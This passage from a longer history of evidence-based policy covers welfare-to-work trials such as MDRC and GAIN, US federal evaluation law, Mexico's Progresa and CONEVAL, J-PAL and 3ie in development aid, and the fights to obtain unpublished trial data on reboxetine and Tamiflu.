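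Taking part hurt commissioners politically. Governors elsewhere boasted about everyone who left welfare, while the trials counted only people who left because of the scheme. Gueron said on the podcast of Princeton University's Industrial Relations Section that if a state announced 50,000 departures, MDRC's studies implied that 40,000 of those people would have left anyway. Still, no state dropped out, and the participating states became known for reliable results. Some commissioners volunteered for further trials even after disappointing findings.

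### Riverside County

California's legislature went further and wrote random assignment into the law for Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a statewide programme of job search and education. Critics of the plan called MDRC's staff Nazis, and a senior legislator threatened to close the study because it would deny people education. But California could not afford to serve everyone eligible, and once legislators accepted this, a lottery seemed fair to them.

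MDRC's *GAIN* covers 33,000 people in six counties who entered the study between early 1988 and mid-1990. At an orientation session, staff randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The first group had to take part in GAIN or risk a cut in benefits. The second could not join but could use other local services. Researchers followed both groups for three years.

Riverside County had the best results. According to *Welfare Reform Notes*, a 1994 summary by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP), the programme raised earnings over three years by an average of $3,113 per person, or 49%, and cut welfare payments by $1,983. Its net cost was $1,597 per person, compared with an average of $3,422 across the six counties. The percentage increase was large partly because earnings were so low. These figures imply that, even with the increase, the programme group earned an average of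 only about $3,200 a year, counting those who earned nothing.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the government saved $2.84 for every dollar it spent in Riverside but only 76 cents per dollar across all six counties, and that GAIN had moved only 3% of people off welfare entirely. It is also unclear whether participants gained financially. WSIPP counted them among those who benefited after three years, while Social Programs That Work, a website that rates evaluations, reports no net financial gain or loss for them in the five-year results.

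Riverside differed from the other counties by urging people to take a job quickly, even a badly paid one. *Riverside GAIN Program* (2018), from the same website, reports that the county also judged its staff partly on how many people they placed, and began enforcement against about a third of participants in their first year. Because the trial compared people within each county, and the counties differed in many ways, it did not prove that the emphasis on quick employment caused Riverside's success. HHS therefore ran a direct test at three sites, randomly assigning people to help finding work quickly, basic education or neither. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, later found that the advantage of the work-first counties disappeared over a longer period, so the three-year results alone would have made readers too confident that education was the worse choice.

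### Evaluation as the price of a waiver

MDRC had needed two years to persuade eight states, but federal officials could offer waivers that almost every governor wanted. Since 1962 they had been able to excuse a state from the rules of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash welfare programme, so that it could try something new. The federal government paid a large share of AFDC benefits, so a state's experiment could increase federal spending.

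Rolston's staff at HHS worked with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for about five years on a rule to prevent this. States that wanted a waiver would have to leave a randomly chosen group of recipients under the old rules. Officials could then compare spending on that group with spending on the people under the new rules to see whether the reform cost more. This gave budget officials their own reason to want a comparison group, regardless of their views on social science.

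The rule became firm only in 1992. Gueron warns against crediting it with all the growth in welfare trials, because the most influential ones came earlier, and California and Florida volunteered for their statewide trials for reasons other than getting a waiver. The rule did bring in states that would never have volunteered. They accepted evaluation grudgingly, so a governor could agree to a trial without any interest in its findings.

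It also soon lost its force. In 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with fixed grants that states could spend largely as they chose, so they no longer needed waivers. States also lost the federal money that had matched their own spending on evaluation. HHS kept the research going by commissioning new trials itself.

### What changed in the welfare laws

The Family Support Act of 1988 required more welfare recipients to take part in activities meant to prepare them for work. Erica Baum, who drafted the Senate version for Moynihan, was impressed that nearly all the states in MDRC's trials had achieved gains using ordinary staff in ordinary offices. The gains were modest, but they encouraged Congress to spend more on such programmes. The trials' findings on costs also affected the Congressional Budget Office's estimates for the legislation. But the law emphasised basic education for people likely to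 stay on welfare for a long time, and nobody had shown that this would work. The first GAIN results suggested that getting people into jobs quickly worked better.

In 1996 Congress ended the entitlement to cash welfare and imposed tough work requirements. The number of people on welfare had risen, and some legislators took the modest gains in the trials as proof that gradual reform had failed. Supporters of fixed grants to states could also cite evidence from the trials that states were willing to enforce serious obligations.

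Ron Haskins, who headed the Republican staff on the House welfare subcommittee, called the trials "the best story I know of how research influenced policy". None of the people Gueron quotes says that either law followed the findings closely. The economist Henry Aaron argued more cautiously that research helps when it shows modest benefits from something politicians already favour. His account fits events better, since similar results supported the expansion of welfare-to-work programmes in 1988 and a much more drastic reform eight years later. The clearest change was in the states, almost all of which adopted work-first programmes.

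MDRC's findings were not seriously contested. It published bad results as well as good ones and refused to recommend a policy. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published *Fighting for Reliable Evidence*, one reviewer admired Gueron for letting MDRC set its own research agenda instead of pursuing every funding opportunity. The Ford Foundation's long support had made that easier, particularly when the government lost interest.

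### The Institute of Education Sciences

Education had no comparable run of trials. In 2002 Congress created the Institute of Education Sciences within the Department of Education to commission research, collect statistics and evaluate programmes. Its director served a six-year term, longer than a president's, and could publish findings without the education secretary's approval. The institute still depended on Congress for its annual budget and on the department for its staff, and it suffered deep cuts in 2025.

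The institute set up the What Works Clearinghouse to tell schools which studies they could trust. Its reviewers rate each study against published standards. A randomised trial can earn the highest rating if it loses few of its participants, and a study without random assignment can earn a lower rating if its groups were similar at the start. The clearinghouse disregards most other studies. Critics nicknamed it the "Nothing Works Clearinghouse" because so few early studies passed.

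The institute's own trials were often disappointing too. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a nonprofit that promoted randomised trials, counted 90 teaching programmes and other interventions tested in these trials, and found positive effects for 11. The other 79 may still have been useful. Pupils in a comparison group also have lessons, so a new reading programme shows a positive effect only if it works better than those lessons.

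Such results are also harder to use. Gueron points out that MDRC could tell a commissioner that a programme had raised earnings by 25% and saved $1.50 for every dollar spent. She doubts commissioners would have done anything with an effect size of 0.15 on a measure that was not their real goal. Education researchers often have only results of that kind to offer, because the outcomes that matter most may be years away.

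### The Evidence Act

By the 2010s OMB was promoting evaluation well beyond welfare and education. In *The Office of Management and Budget*, Stack (2018) credits OMB with helping to establish evidence reforms across the government under President Obama. Congress then made some of this work compulsory in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. Each large federal agency had to appoint an evaluation officer, publish a learning agenda, and publish an annual plan for its most important evaluations. A learning agenda sets out the questions an agency needs to answer over several years and how it will find the evidence.

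The act provided no money for the evaluations. Reformers had already suggested reserving 1% of programme funds for them, as the Social Innovation Research Center's *What Does the Federal Evidence Infrastructure Look Like?* mentions, but Congress did not include the proposal. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Irreparable Damage Being Done to Federal Policy Research and Evaluation* puts federal evaluation contracts in 2024 at $400 million out of total spending of $6.75 trillion, or about 6 cents per $1,000. The sum is tiny, although the comparison exaggerates the neglect because the total includes debt interest and other spending that nobody would put through a trial.

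Loren DeJonge Schulman oversaw evidence policy at OMB until January 2025. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published her assessment of the law, *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*. She calls the act a major achievement. Before it, an official who asked whether a programme worked could seem hostile to it, and the act made the question a normal part of management. It gave people who wanted to ask such questions a job title and a common vocabulary. Pressure from OMB, Congress and government auditors also kept agencies working on evidence when their own motivation would have fallen short.

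Her main criticism is that the movement paid more attention to supplying evidence than to demand for it. Agencies sometimes wrote learning agendas because the law required them, although the people running programmes had not asked for answers. They then posted the questions deep in government websites, where researchers who might have helped never saw them. Evaluation officers frequently held two or three jobs, often with no staff and no protected budget. The act required the government's personnel office to create a job classification for evaluators, but the office had still not finished it years after the deadline. Agencies therefore hired evaluators under general categories, which made it hard to promote qualified people.

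Evaluations also routinely finished after the budget decisions they were supposed to inform, and Schulman advises that "a finding that arrives late doesn't exist". She also says that many political leaders do not want to learn that their idea failed, so better timing alone would not have been enough. She does not count late or unused evaluations, so it is unclear from her essay how common the problem was. But she had been responsible for making the system work and had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

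A completed trial may lead to little change. *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking*, another FAS essay, describes a programme in Washington, D.C., that gives pupils scholarships to attend private schools. Congress ordered a large randomised evaluation, which found that the offer of a scholarship increased graduation rates and parents' satisfaction but did not raise academic achievement. The essay suggests that the Department of Education could have limited the scholarships to schools with a record of raising achievement, but finds no evidence of a meaningful change.

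The welfare trials suggest that Schulman's rule about lateness is too strict. GAIN's three-year results appeared six years after the first people entered the study, but legislators and state officials used them because they were still arguing about whether to put work or education first. MDRC had deliberately chosen questions that were likely to stay relevant, and before its researchers collected any data, it had recruited commissioners who needed an answer. The Evidence Act required agencies to publish their questions but did not require anyone who controlled a budget to respond to the answers. Schulman writes that when evidence did affect decisions, it was usually because someone who controlled a budget had wanted it. The OMB team she led, which had pressed agencies to take the work seriously, no longer exists.

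## International development from 1997 to 2012: Progresa, J-PAL and 3ie

In August 1997, Mexico launched Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural mothers who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. Mexican presidents tended to scrap their predecessors' social programmes, so Santiago Levy, the deputy finance minister who designed Progresa, hoped that independent evidence would protect it.

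Mexico's government could not bring Progresa to every poor village at once, so it used the delay to create a comparison group. It randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait about a year and a half. According to *A Look Back at Two Decades of Progress* (2022), a timeline from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, this was the first large randomised evaluation of a social programme in a lower-income country.

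T. Paul Schultz, an economist at Yale, found that Progresa raised school enrolment in the first eight grades by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Most younger children already attended, which left little room for improvement. The gain was 14.8 points among girls who had finished primary school. Paul Gertler and Simone Boyce found that children in the programme were ill about 23% less often. A similar programme in Colombia, however, raised attendance without improving academic performance, according to *The impact of impact evaluation* (Manning, Goldman and Hernández Licona, 2020), a review of how developing countries use impact evaluations.

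In 2000 Vicente Fox won the presidency, ending 71 years of rule by one party. His government kept Progresa, renamed it Oportunidades and extended it to the cities. Manning and colleagues credit the evaluation with supporting that decision, and report that the programme grew from 250,000 families to over 5 million. But it already covered some 2.6 million families by the end of 1999, and any president would have hesitated to stop paying so many people. Reviewers at the Inter-American Development Bank concluded, more cautiously, that the evaluation had made it politically harder to end the programme. Over 60 countries have since copied the programme.

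### Mexico's evaluation council

In 2001 Mexico's Congress required an outside evaluation of every federal social programme. A law that took effect in 2004 created a permanent body to oversee these evaluations, the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL), which began operating in 2006.

Six academic researchers held most of the seats on CONEVAL's governing council. A national commission made up largely of state officials elected them after an open call, so the president could not choose them. But the president appointed the executive secretary, who ran the staff, and the social development minister also had a seat. In 2019 the government replaced the first executive secretary, Gonzalo Hernández Licona, soon after he publicly criticised budget cuts. Mexico abolished CONEVAL in 2025.

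CONEVAL judged its performance by how much people used its evaluations. It sent Congress a short assessment of every social programme before the annual budget debate, which avoided the lateness that Schulman complained of in Washington. After an evaluation, programme managers had to draw up an improvement plan, and later evaluations checked whether they had carried it out. This came close to a duty to respond, under which a named person must accept a finding or publicly explain why not. However, managers decided which recommendations to prioritise.

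Manning and colleagues, who include Hernández Licona, count 2,060 changes that programmes made in response between 2011 and 2019. Of these, 1,306 corrected activities or procedures and 591 substantially redirected a programme. But only about 11 of the council's 2,800 or more evaluations measured impact against a counterfactual. The others mostly examined design, management or results, so the changes mainly show that Mexico got better at running its programmes, and are weaker evidence that it abandoned the ones that didn't work.

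### The Poverty Action Lab

Mexico's trial had needed a government willing to delay part of a national programme. Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan, wanted to run trials with smaller partners too. In 2003 they founded the Poverty Action Lab, later renamed the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) after a donor's father.

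J-PAL is a network of professors who keep their university posts. A professor and an organisation that runs a programme, often a charity, agree on a question that matters to both. The organisation delivers the programme, the researchers decide by lottery which schools or villages receive it, and field staff collect the data. The organisation gets a test it could not have designed alone, and the professor gets a result to publish. A university pays the professor's salary, so an unwelcome finding does not threaten that salary, though the professor still needs the organisation's cooperation.

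Banerjee had already worked this way with Seva Mandir, an Indian charity that wanted to know whether a second teacher would improve its village education centres. The researchers chose 21 of its 42 centres by lottery, and the charity added a second teacher at each. Those centres opened on more days, but test scores stayed the same. Seva Mandir spent the money on more promising programmes instead, according to the Center for Global Development's *When Will We Ever Learn?* (2006). The charity could act at once because it had asked the question itself and controlled the budget.

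J-PAL grew quickly and has more recently begun to study AI tools. Banerjee, Duflo and their colleague Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experimental work on poverty. But J-PAL depended on willing partners, and an aid agency that preferred not to test its programmes could decline to take part.

### Why agencies paid for too few studies

In 2004 the Center for Global Development set up a working group to find out why aid agencies and governments so rarely tested what they funded. The Gates and Hewlett foundations paid for it. According to the Center's website, Ruth Levine, one of the group's three chairs, said at the launch of its report that she had started working in development in 1990 and could find no systematic body of knowledge from decades of similar programmes.

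The other chairs were the economists William Savedoff and Nancy Birdsall. They recruited Duflo from J-PAL and Judith Gueron from MDRC, along with public health researchers, staff of the Gates Foundation, and officials from aid agencies and developing countries. Gertler and François Bourguignon, both then at the World Bank, also joined. Some members were enthusiastic about trials, while others doubted that anyone wanted them. The group deliberated for 18 months and consulted people in cities including Delhi, Cape Town and Mexico City.

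It found plenty of reports but few that could isolate a programme's effect. The International Labour Organization had reviewed 127 studies of community health insurance, which donors had promoted for decades, and only two had been designed to show what the schemes achieved. At the Inter-American Development Bank, 97 of 593 active projects had collected data on the people they served, and only 18 had data on anyone else for comparison.

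The group's main explanation was that the knowledge from an evaluation is partly a public good. Once it exists, anyone can use it without using it up. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and would save ten agencies $300,000 each. Together they would save $3 million, so the trial is worth doing. But an agency that paid for it alone would lose $700,000, while the other nine would get their savings without paying. If every agency waits for another to pay, nobody runs the trial. If they share the cost equally, each pays $100,000 and comes out $200,000 ahead.

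The group acknowledged that evaluations are not pure public goods. An agency learns most from a study of its own programme, which explains why agencies paid for some trials but too few. Timing also discouraged evaluation, because researchers usually have to plan a comparison group before a programme starts, when its managers are busy launching it and results are years away. A bad result could also hurt fundraising, and managers had more freedom to choose their favourite projects when nobody knew what worked.

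Many people in aid agencies thought trials were too expensive or unethical. The group argued that the cost should be weighed against the value of the knowledge, since a small trial could determine the future of a much larger programme. Like MDRC, it defended lotteries as ethical because places were limited anyway. It also cited Progresa, where the evaluation had dispelled opponents' fear that giving cash to mothers might expose them to domestic violence.

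### Choosing a design

The group agreed that agencies needed a common council. The council would set standards for good evaluations, review plans and finished studies, identify the questions that mattered to many countries, and give small grants to design evaluations while programmes were still being planned.

Members could not agree on whether the council should also hold a large common fund and commission studies. Opponents feared that this would take money from existing evaluations and lead agencies to feel that evaluation was now someone else's job. Supporters replied that a council without money would not solve the public-good problem. They also thought outsiders would trust a study more if the agency being evaluated had not commissioned it.

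Center for Global Development staff and members compared several ways to set up such a council. A committee of people on loan from the agencies would be cheapest, but would have little independence and struggle to enforce technical standards. A special programme inside an existing organisation could hire its own experts but would depend on its host. A separate secretariat with an elected board would cost the most but have the best chance of being independent and rigorous. The group left the choice to the organisations that would have to fund the council.

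Bourguignon and Gertler added a written reservation that worried about a new bureaucracy with an interest in managing money, and about burdening organisations that already did good evaluations. The three chairs replied that they were "puzzled", because membership would be voluntary and nobody would have to submit a study for review.

### What helped and what got in the way

In the Center for Global Development's *Impact Evaluation* (2016), Levine and Savedoff recalled that the campaign, ten years earlier, had met a "firestorm" in aid agencies' evaluation departments. Staff there mostly studied how programmes ran and had less experience of measuring impact. Critics also saw the campaign as a crusade to impose randomised trials. The campaign's report had recommended starting with the policy question and then choosing the method, but the founders admit that some members of the group did want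 a crusade.

The World Bank delayed the report's publication by a year with objections that Levine and Savedoff found confusing. They suspect the bank wanted money for its own evaluation programmes. This is one side's account, but the bank and the new body did compete for money. *"When Will We Ever Learn?" Mexico and Britain Take the Question Seriously* (Droggitis, 2011) notes that Spain gave €11 million to an evaluation fund at the World Bank and did not join the new body.

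The founders credit much of their success to the group's mix of believers and sceptics, and to starting with a problem and no fixed solution. After the report came out, they spent two more years meeting with governments, agencies and foundations to turn the proposal into an organisation, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie). They now think the controversy helped, because it drew attention to a subject that a colleague had called too "wonky" to interest anyone.

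### How 3ie worked

The Center for Global Development's *Evaluation Gap Update* (2008) reports that 3ie became a legal entity in May 2008. Howard White was its first director. Its members had chosen the most independent of the group's options, a separate organisation, and had funded it to commission studies.

3ie's *Founding Document for Establishing the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation* (2008) set out who controlled the organization. Government agencies, development banks, aid donors, foundations and charities could become voting members. A ministry in a low-income country paid at least $20,000 a year. A large foundation paid at least $100,000, with a suggested contribution of up to $2 million. Each member had one vote regardless of what it paid. Universities and research firms could attend meetings but could not vote, which kept the people who wanted grants from choosing the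 board.

The members elected a board of at least five commissioners and were to try to include three from low- or middle-income countries and two with expertise in impact evaluation. The board hired the director and approved the questions on which 3ie would invite proposals. Researchers could also propose their own questions, or apply for money to plan an evaluation or to summarise existing ones. The larger the grant, the less the director could decide alone:

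| Size of grant | Outside review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | None required | Director |
| Up to $100,000 | At least two experts | Director |
| Up to $1.5 million | Panel of at least five experts | Director |
| Above $1.5 million | Panel of at least five experts | Board |

Reviewers were not allowed to have conflicts of interest. If the director wanted to overrule a panel, the board decided. Applicants had a better chance if they could show, for example with letters of support, that officials or local people wanted the answer.

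Every team that took a grant had to register its study in advance, submit the plan and the final report to independent review, and share its data so others could check the analysis. 3ie would publish each study once it passed review, so an agency could not bury an embarrassing result, as it could with a study it had commissioned itself. The weak point was that members could get priority for grants, and many of them ran the kinds of programme under study. The founding document limited any one member to a quarter of the grant money over three years.

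In early 2010, 3ie received good proposals worth about $20 million from a single call but had $10 million to give, according to Center for Global Development (2010). By 2011, Britain's aid department had committed more than $21 million to 3ie, slightly more than the Gates Foundation. Other members included Uganda, Pakistan and several European donors.

Voluntary membership did not solve the free-rider problem, though, because anyone could read 3ie's studies without paying. For most of its history, 3ie relied heavily on the British aid department and the Gates and Hewlett foundations. Britain's share of its income fell from 25% in 2017 to 6% in 2018 as one large grant ended. Donors also moved from general support towards funding particular projects, which gave 3ie less freedom to choose its questions. Levine and Savedoff proposed that all countries and agencies give 0.1% of the money they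 disbursed each year to 3ie or a similar fund, but no such agreement followed. 3ie's dependence on a few donors became more dangerous when American aid money disappeared in 2025.

### The number of studies

Researchers published far more evaluations in the decade after 2004 than in the one before. *When Will We Ever Learn … To Change Policy* (Shi, Zhang and Rozelle, 2015) counts the studies in 3ie's database, which admits only those with a credible comparison group. The database held 92 education studies from 1995 to 2004 and 512 from the following ten years. Health studies rose from 272 in the first period, or about 27 a year, to about 130 a year. Across all subjects, the total passed 500 studies a year and levelled off after 2011.

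3ie paid for only a small part of the growth in impact evaluations. Manning and colleagues credit it with 128 evaluations by 2020, about three months' output for the whole field. Universities, J-PAL and the World Bank produced many more, and some of the growth began before 3ie existed. Levine and Savedoff say only that their initiative plausibly contributed.

3ie probably contributed more by making studies easier to find and compare. It built the database and helped organise systematic reviews in development. In 2010 it produced the first evidence gap map, a grid showing which treatments and outcomes researchers have studied and which they have neglected. Marie Gaarder, now 3ie's director, led the team, which entered the data by hand in a spreadsheet.

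Transport received 10.5% of aid between 2008 and 2017 but accounted for only 0.8% of impact evaluations, according to figures Gaarder has presented. Health received 7.1% of the aid and accounted for 25.3% of the evaluations. Vaccine reminders are much easier to randomise than motorways, and researchers understandably studied the sectors where their methods worked best.

### How often the studies changed a programme

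The best figures on use come from 3ie's own review of its products, which Manning and colleagues describe. Staff reviewed 324 products, including 234 impact evaluations, and found evidence that people had used 86 of the products. These had led to 30 changes in the design of a policy or programme, seven expansions and two closures. If each of those 39 changes came from a different product, about 12% of the products had directly changed a policy or programme.

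That figure is rough. 3ie was counting its own successes, and the products included maps and working papers that could hardly have changed a particular programme. 3ie may also have missed some changes. It more often found studies that had informed a discussion (40 cases) or the design of another programme (27). It later used contribution tracing, which examines whether the evidence supports the claim that a study influenced a decision. By 2020 it had collected over 170 examples of use from 102 studies, according to Devex's *3 ways of creating impactful research*. Contribution tracing was a more careful method, but the examples again included contributions to discussions as well as decisions.

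Other organisations also had a mixed record. The World Bank's internal evaluators reported in 2012 that at most a third of the Bank's impact evaluations had affected decisions to continue, expand, shrink or cancel a programme, or to design its successor. The Inter-American Development Bank planned 531 impact evaluations between 2006 and 2016, but 151 never went ahead, and it left 58% of its studies unpublished.

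Evaluations can be worth paying for even if few are used, provided the decisions they influence are big enough. An Inter-American Development Bank study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave schoolchildren cheap computers, found no effect on their achievement. At least three countries then cancelled the programme or decided against it. Savedoff told Manning and colleagues that millions would otherwise have been wasted.

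Critics had complained from the start that impact evaluation served researchers and donors more than the countries being studied. Gaarder recalled in a discussion published by 3ie that protesters at its first conference, in Cairo, called impact evaluations northern, naive and blind to local context. Figures from a World Bank fund partly support the critics. Over three rounds of applications, 63 of the successful lead researchers came from North America or Europe, three from Asia, one from Latin America and none from Africa. Donors often commissioned studies to account for their own spending, so local officials had no particular reason to read them.

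Researchers also tended to test programmes that governments were not running. Shi and colleagues cite a review of school trials in which researchers delivered 86% of the health and nutrition programmes tested, and governments only 11%. A minister could reasonably doubt that ordinary teachers would get the same results.

A political promise may override even a government's own study. South Africa evaluated an extra year of schooling before primary school and found that it did not improve learning in poor schools in the weaker provinces. The evaluators advised raising the quality of the program before expanding it. Officials worked on the curriculum and teacher training, but the governing party still campaigned in 2019 on a promise of two extra years.

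Manning, Goldman and Hernández Licona conclude that countries are "almost certainly somewhat" better at using development money than in 2006, but doubt that the change was as large as the working group had hoped. They think the group paid too little attention to whether developing countries would own and commission the evaluations themselves. All three have sat on 3ie's board, which might incline them to be generous.

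Supporters of the movement have two replies. Chris Whitty, a British medical scientist and government adviser, argued that researchers must build up a supply of good studies before demand appears, as they had in medicine. Rachel Glennerster, then chief economist of Britain's aid department, thought that evaluations did the most good when they improved general understanding and the least when they judged one-off programmes. A series of J-PAL studies offers some support for her view. They helped persuade health agencies to give away mosquito nets instead of charging for them, and a count of changes to the programmes under study would not include that effect.

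Few experiments have tested whether officials act on research when they know about it. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the share of municipalities that sent such letters by 10 percentage points. The letters were cheap, and mayors could send them without closing an existing program.

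By 2020 the Center for Global Development had seen so much research go unused that it convened a second working group to ask how impact evaluations could be more useful to decision-makers. The first group had asked why there were so few evaluations.

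## Outside checks on company claims from 2009 to 2014

An aid agency can ignore a disappointing evaluation, but other researchers can usually visit the same villages and do their own. Drug companies that test their own products are harder to check, because they own the results and few outsiders can afford to repeat a trial of several hundred patients. In 2009, Germany's drug assessors and a group of Cochrane reviewers each tried to judge a medicine and found that its maker held most of the evidence. That year, economists in India began an experiment with another kind of private claim, the pollution readings that factories bought from auditors.

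### Reboxetine

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses treatments for the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers for about 70 million people. The committee asked IQWiG to examine three antidepressants, including reboxetine, which Pfizer sold as Edronax. It had been on the German market since 1997, although American regulators had turned it down. Doctors did not prescribe it much, but a day's dose cost about four times as much as a day's dose of an SSRI, the most common type of antidepressant.

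According to *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010), IQWiG asked Pfizer to sign an agreement to list every reboxetine trial it had sponsored, hand over full reports of the relevant ones and allow IQWiG to publish the data. The list was essential because, without one, a company can choose which trials the assessors see.

Pfizer did not provide a complete list. IQWiG's researchers then searched the literature and found review articles that mentioned unpublished trials. They counted at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, but had usable data on only about 1,600.

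In June 2009, IQWiG declared that no meaningful assessment of the drug was possible, rather than assessing it on the published third of the data and adding a warning. In a press release, *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), it accused the company of withholding the rest and said Pfizer had given no reason for refusing. GlaxoSmithKline had supplied everything IQWiG wanted on another of the three drugs, so the request was evidently practical.

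Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data. IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009), published with the final report that November, attributes this to public pressure. Pfizer also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the committee could stop insurers from paying for a drug with no proven benefit.

Eyding and colleagues analysed 13 trials of short-term treatment, with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Pharmacia & Upjohn and its successor, Pharmacia, had sponsored all but one of the trials before Pfizer took over Pharmacia. Pharmacia & Upjohn was a descendant of the firm that had kept its Panalba studies from the FDA.

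The published trials exaggerated reboxetine's benefit over placebo by 99% to 115%, depending on the outcome. These percentages refer to odds ratios, which compare the odds of recovery on the drug with the odds on placebo, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Using all the trials, the odds ratio for remission was 1.17, with a plausible range of 0.91 to 1.51, so the drug may have done nothing. If 40 of every 100 patients recover on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 44 would recover on the drug, while a ratio twice as high means about 61. A doctor who read only the journals could have expected about 21 extra recoveries per 100 patients, when the best estimate from the full evidence was about four.

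The full data also showed that patients on reboxetine were less likely to recover than those on SSRIs, and more likely than those on placebo to stop treatment because of side effects. Earlier reviews had missed this. Two of them, each written with an employee of the sponsor, left out most of the placebo-controlled trials the company had completed. NICE had also relied on published studies, and its depression guideline called reboxetine superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants. Its independence from the manufacturer did not help, because NICE had no way of knowing what was missing.

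In September 2010 the committee ended insurance cover for reboxetine except in individual cases with a good medical justification (G-BA, *Arzneimittel zur Behandlung der Depression mit dem Wirkstoff Reboxetin*, 2010). Pfizer continued to defend the drug. It said it disclosed its results to regulators worldwide, according to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine*. But regulators did not publish their full assessments of reboxetine, so this disclosure did little to help outside assessors.

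European regulators then disagreed with IQWiG. *Reboxetine* (2011), a British government notice, criticises Eyding and colleagues for dropping a trial from one of their main calculations because its result was so favourable. The trial had only 52 patients, all in hospital, and an odds ratio of 11.43. When the regulators put it back and added older trials from the original licence application, patients on reboxetine were more likely to respond than those on placebo, with an odds ratio of 1.47. The regulators concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks.

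The objection is reasonable, because leaving out a valid trial because it is an outlier can introduce bias. But the German researchers had reported the trial and explained that the drug might work better in hospital patients, which the regulators also thought likely. The regulators' calculation compared reboxetine only with placebo, while the German committee also had to consider that patients could take cheaper drugs with better evidence. Both sides now had the unpublished trials and could argue openly about which ones to count.

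### What German law required

When IQWiG first asked for the reboxetine data, German law did not oblige Pfizer to supply it. In 2005, IQWiG and the association of research-based drug companies had made a data-sharing agreement, and international industry bodies had promised greater openness, but companies still repeatedly refused IQWiG's requests.

The German parliament passed a law on drug prices in November 2010 that took effect in January 2011. G-BA's *The benefit assessment of medicinal products* describes the procedure. A company that launches a drug with a new active ingredient must submit a dossier comparing it with a treatment that G-BA chooses. G-BA or IQWiG publishes an assessment within three months, and the company and outside experts can comment. After another three months, G-BA decides how much benefit, if any, the drug adds over that treatment. Price negotiations with the insurers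 start from that decision.

The accompanying regulation, *Arzneimittel-Nutzenbewertungsverordnung* (2010), specifies what the dossier must contain. The company has to include the results, reports and protocols of every study it sponsored on the drug, and any available information on studies that are still running or that it abandoned. It must also prove the added benefit itself, because the committee has no duty to search for evidence.

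This changed what a company stood to gain by withholding data. Pfizer had been able to keep selling reboxetine at its usual price while IQWiG searched for missing trials. Suppose a company wants €2,000 a year for its drug and the comparison treatment costs €600. Under the new law, insurers will pay no more than about €600 if the company fails to prove an added benefit.

There is little reason to credit the law to the reboxetine case alone, since Parliament was trying to control drug prices. The law fell short of IQWiG's request for an EU-wide duty to publish all trial results, including those for drugs already on sale. Its dossier rules did not cover most of the medicines that German patients were already taking.

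### Tamiflu

Cochrane's reviewers had a harder time with Roche's Tamiflu (oseltamivir), partly because no single government had asked them to decide whether to pay for it. Tamiflu shortens flu symptoms, but governments that bought millions of doses for a pandemic hoped it would also reduce pneumonia, hospital admissions and deaths.

Much of the evidence for those larger benefits came from a 2003 article by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, several of them Roche employees. It pooled ten Roche trials and reported that among people with confirmed flu, Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by 59% and complications that needed antibiotics, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, by 55%. Cochrane reviewers led by Tom Jefferson relied on the article in their 2006 review.

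In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, used Cochrane's public comment system to point out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in a journal. The reviewers had accepted the other eight based on Kaiser's summary. Jefferson's team asked Kaiser for the data, and he referred them to Roche. The company offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement itself secret. They refused. In their *BMJ* update that December, they left out the eight trials and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether Tamiflu prevented complications.

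The team later stopped using journal articles altogether. An article is usually a few pages long, and its authors choose which outcomes to describe. The company also writes a clinical study report for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages. It normally includes the trial's protocol and amendments, the analysis plan, and tables of every outcome and side effect. A reader can use it to check, for instance, how the researchers defined pneumonia or whether they changed the main outcome partway through.

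Regulators who had read such reports were more cautious than the officials buying the drug. The FDA required Tamiflu's label to say that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu, while other American health officials cited Kaiser's article to support stockpiling. Peter Doshi, a member of Jefferson's team, and two colleagues pointed out this contradiction in *PLoS Medicine* in 2012.

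Getting the reports took more than four years. Roche publicly promised full reports in December 2009 but at first sent only the opening parts of ten reports. The European Medicines Agency released more in 2011, after the European Ombudsman criticised it for withholding trial reports on two diet drugs. The *BMJ* then published the reviewers' correspondence with Roche and the health agencies to embarrass them into releasing the rest. Roche handed over its remaining reports in 2013, and GlaxoSmithKline supplied those for its similar drug, Relenza.

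Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, set out to use every study report from the placebo-controlled trials of these drugs, published or not, along with regulators' comments. For Tamiflu, they analysed 20 trials with 9,623 participants. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but had no significant effect on hospital admissions.

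The finding on pneumonia was less clear. Participants who took Tamiflu reported about one fewer case per 100 people treated, but most trials did not confirm the diagnosis with an X-ray or similar test. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the difference was not statistically significant. Tamiflu also caused vomiting in about one in 22 adults who took it as a treatment.

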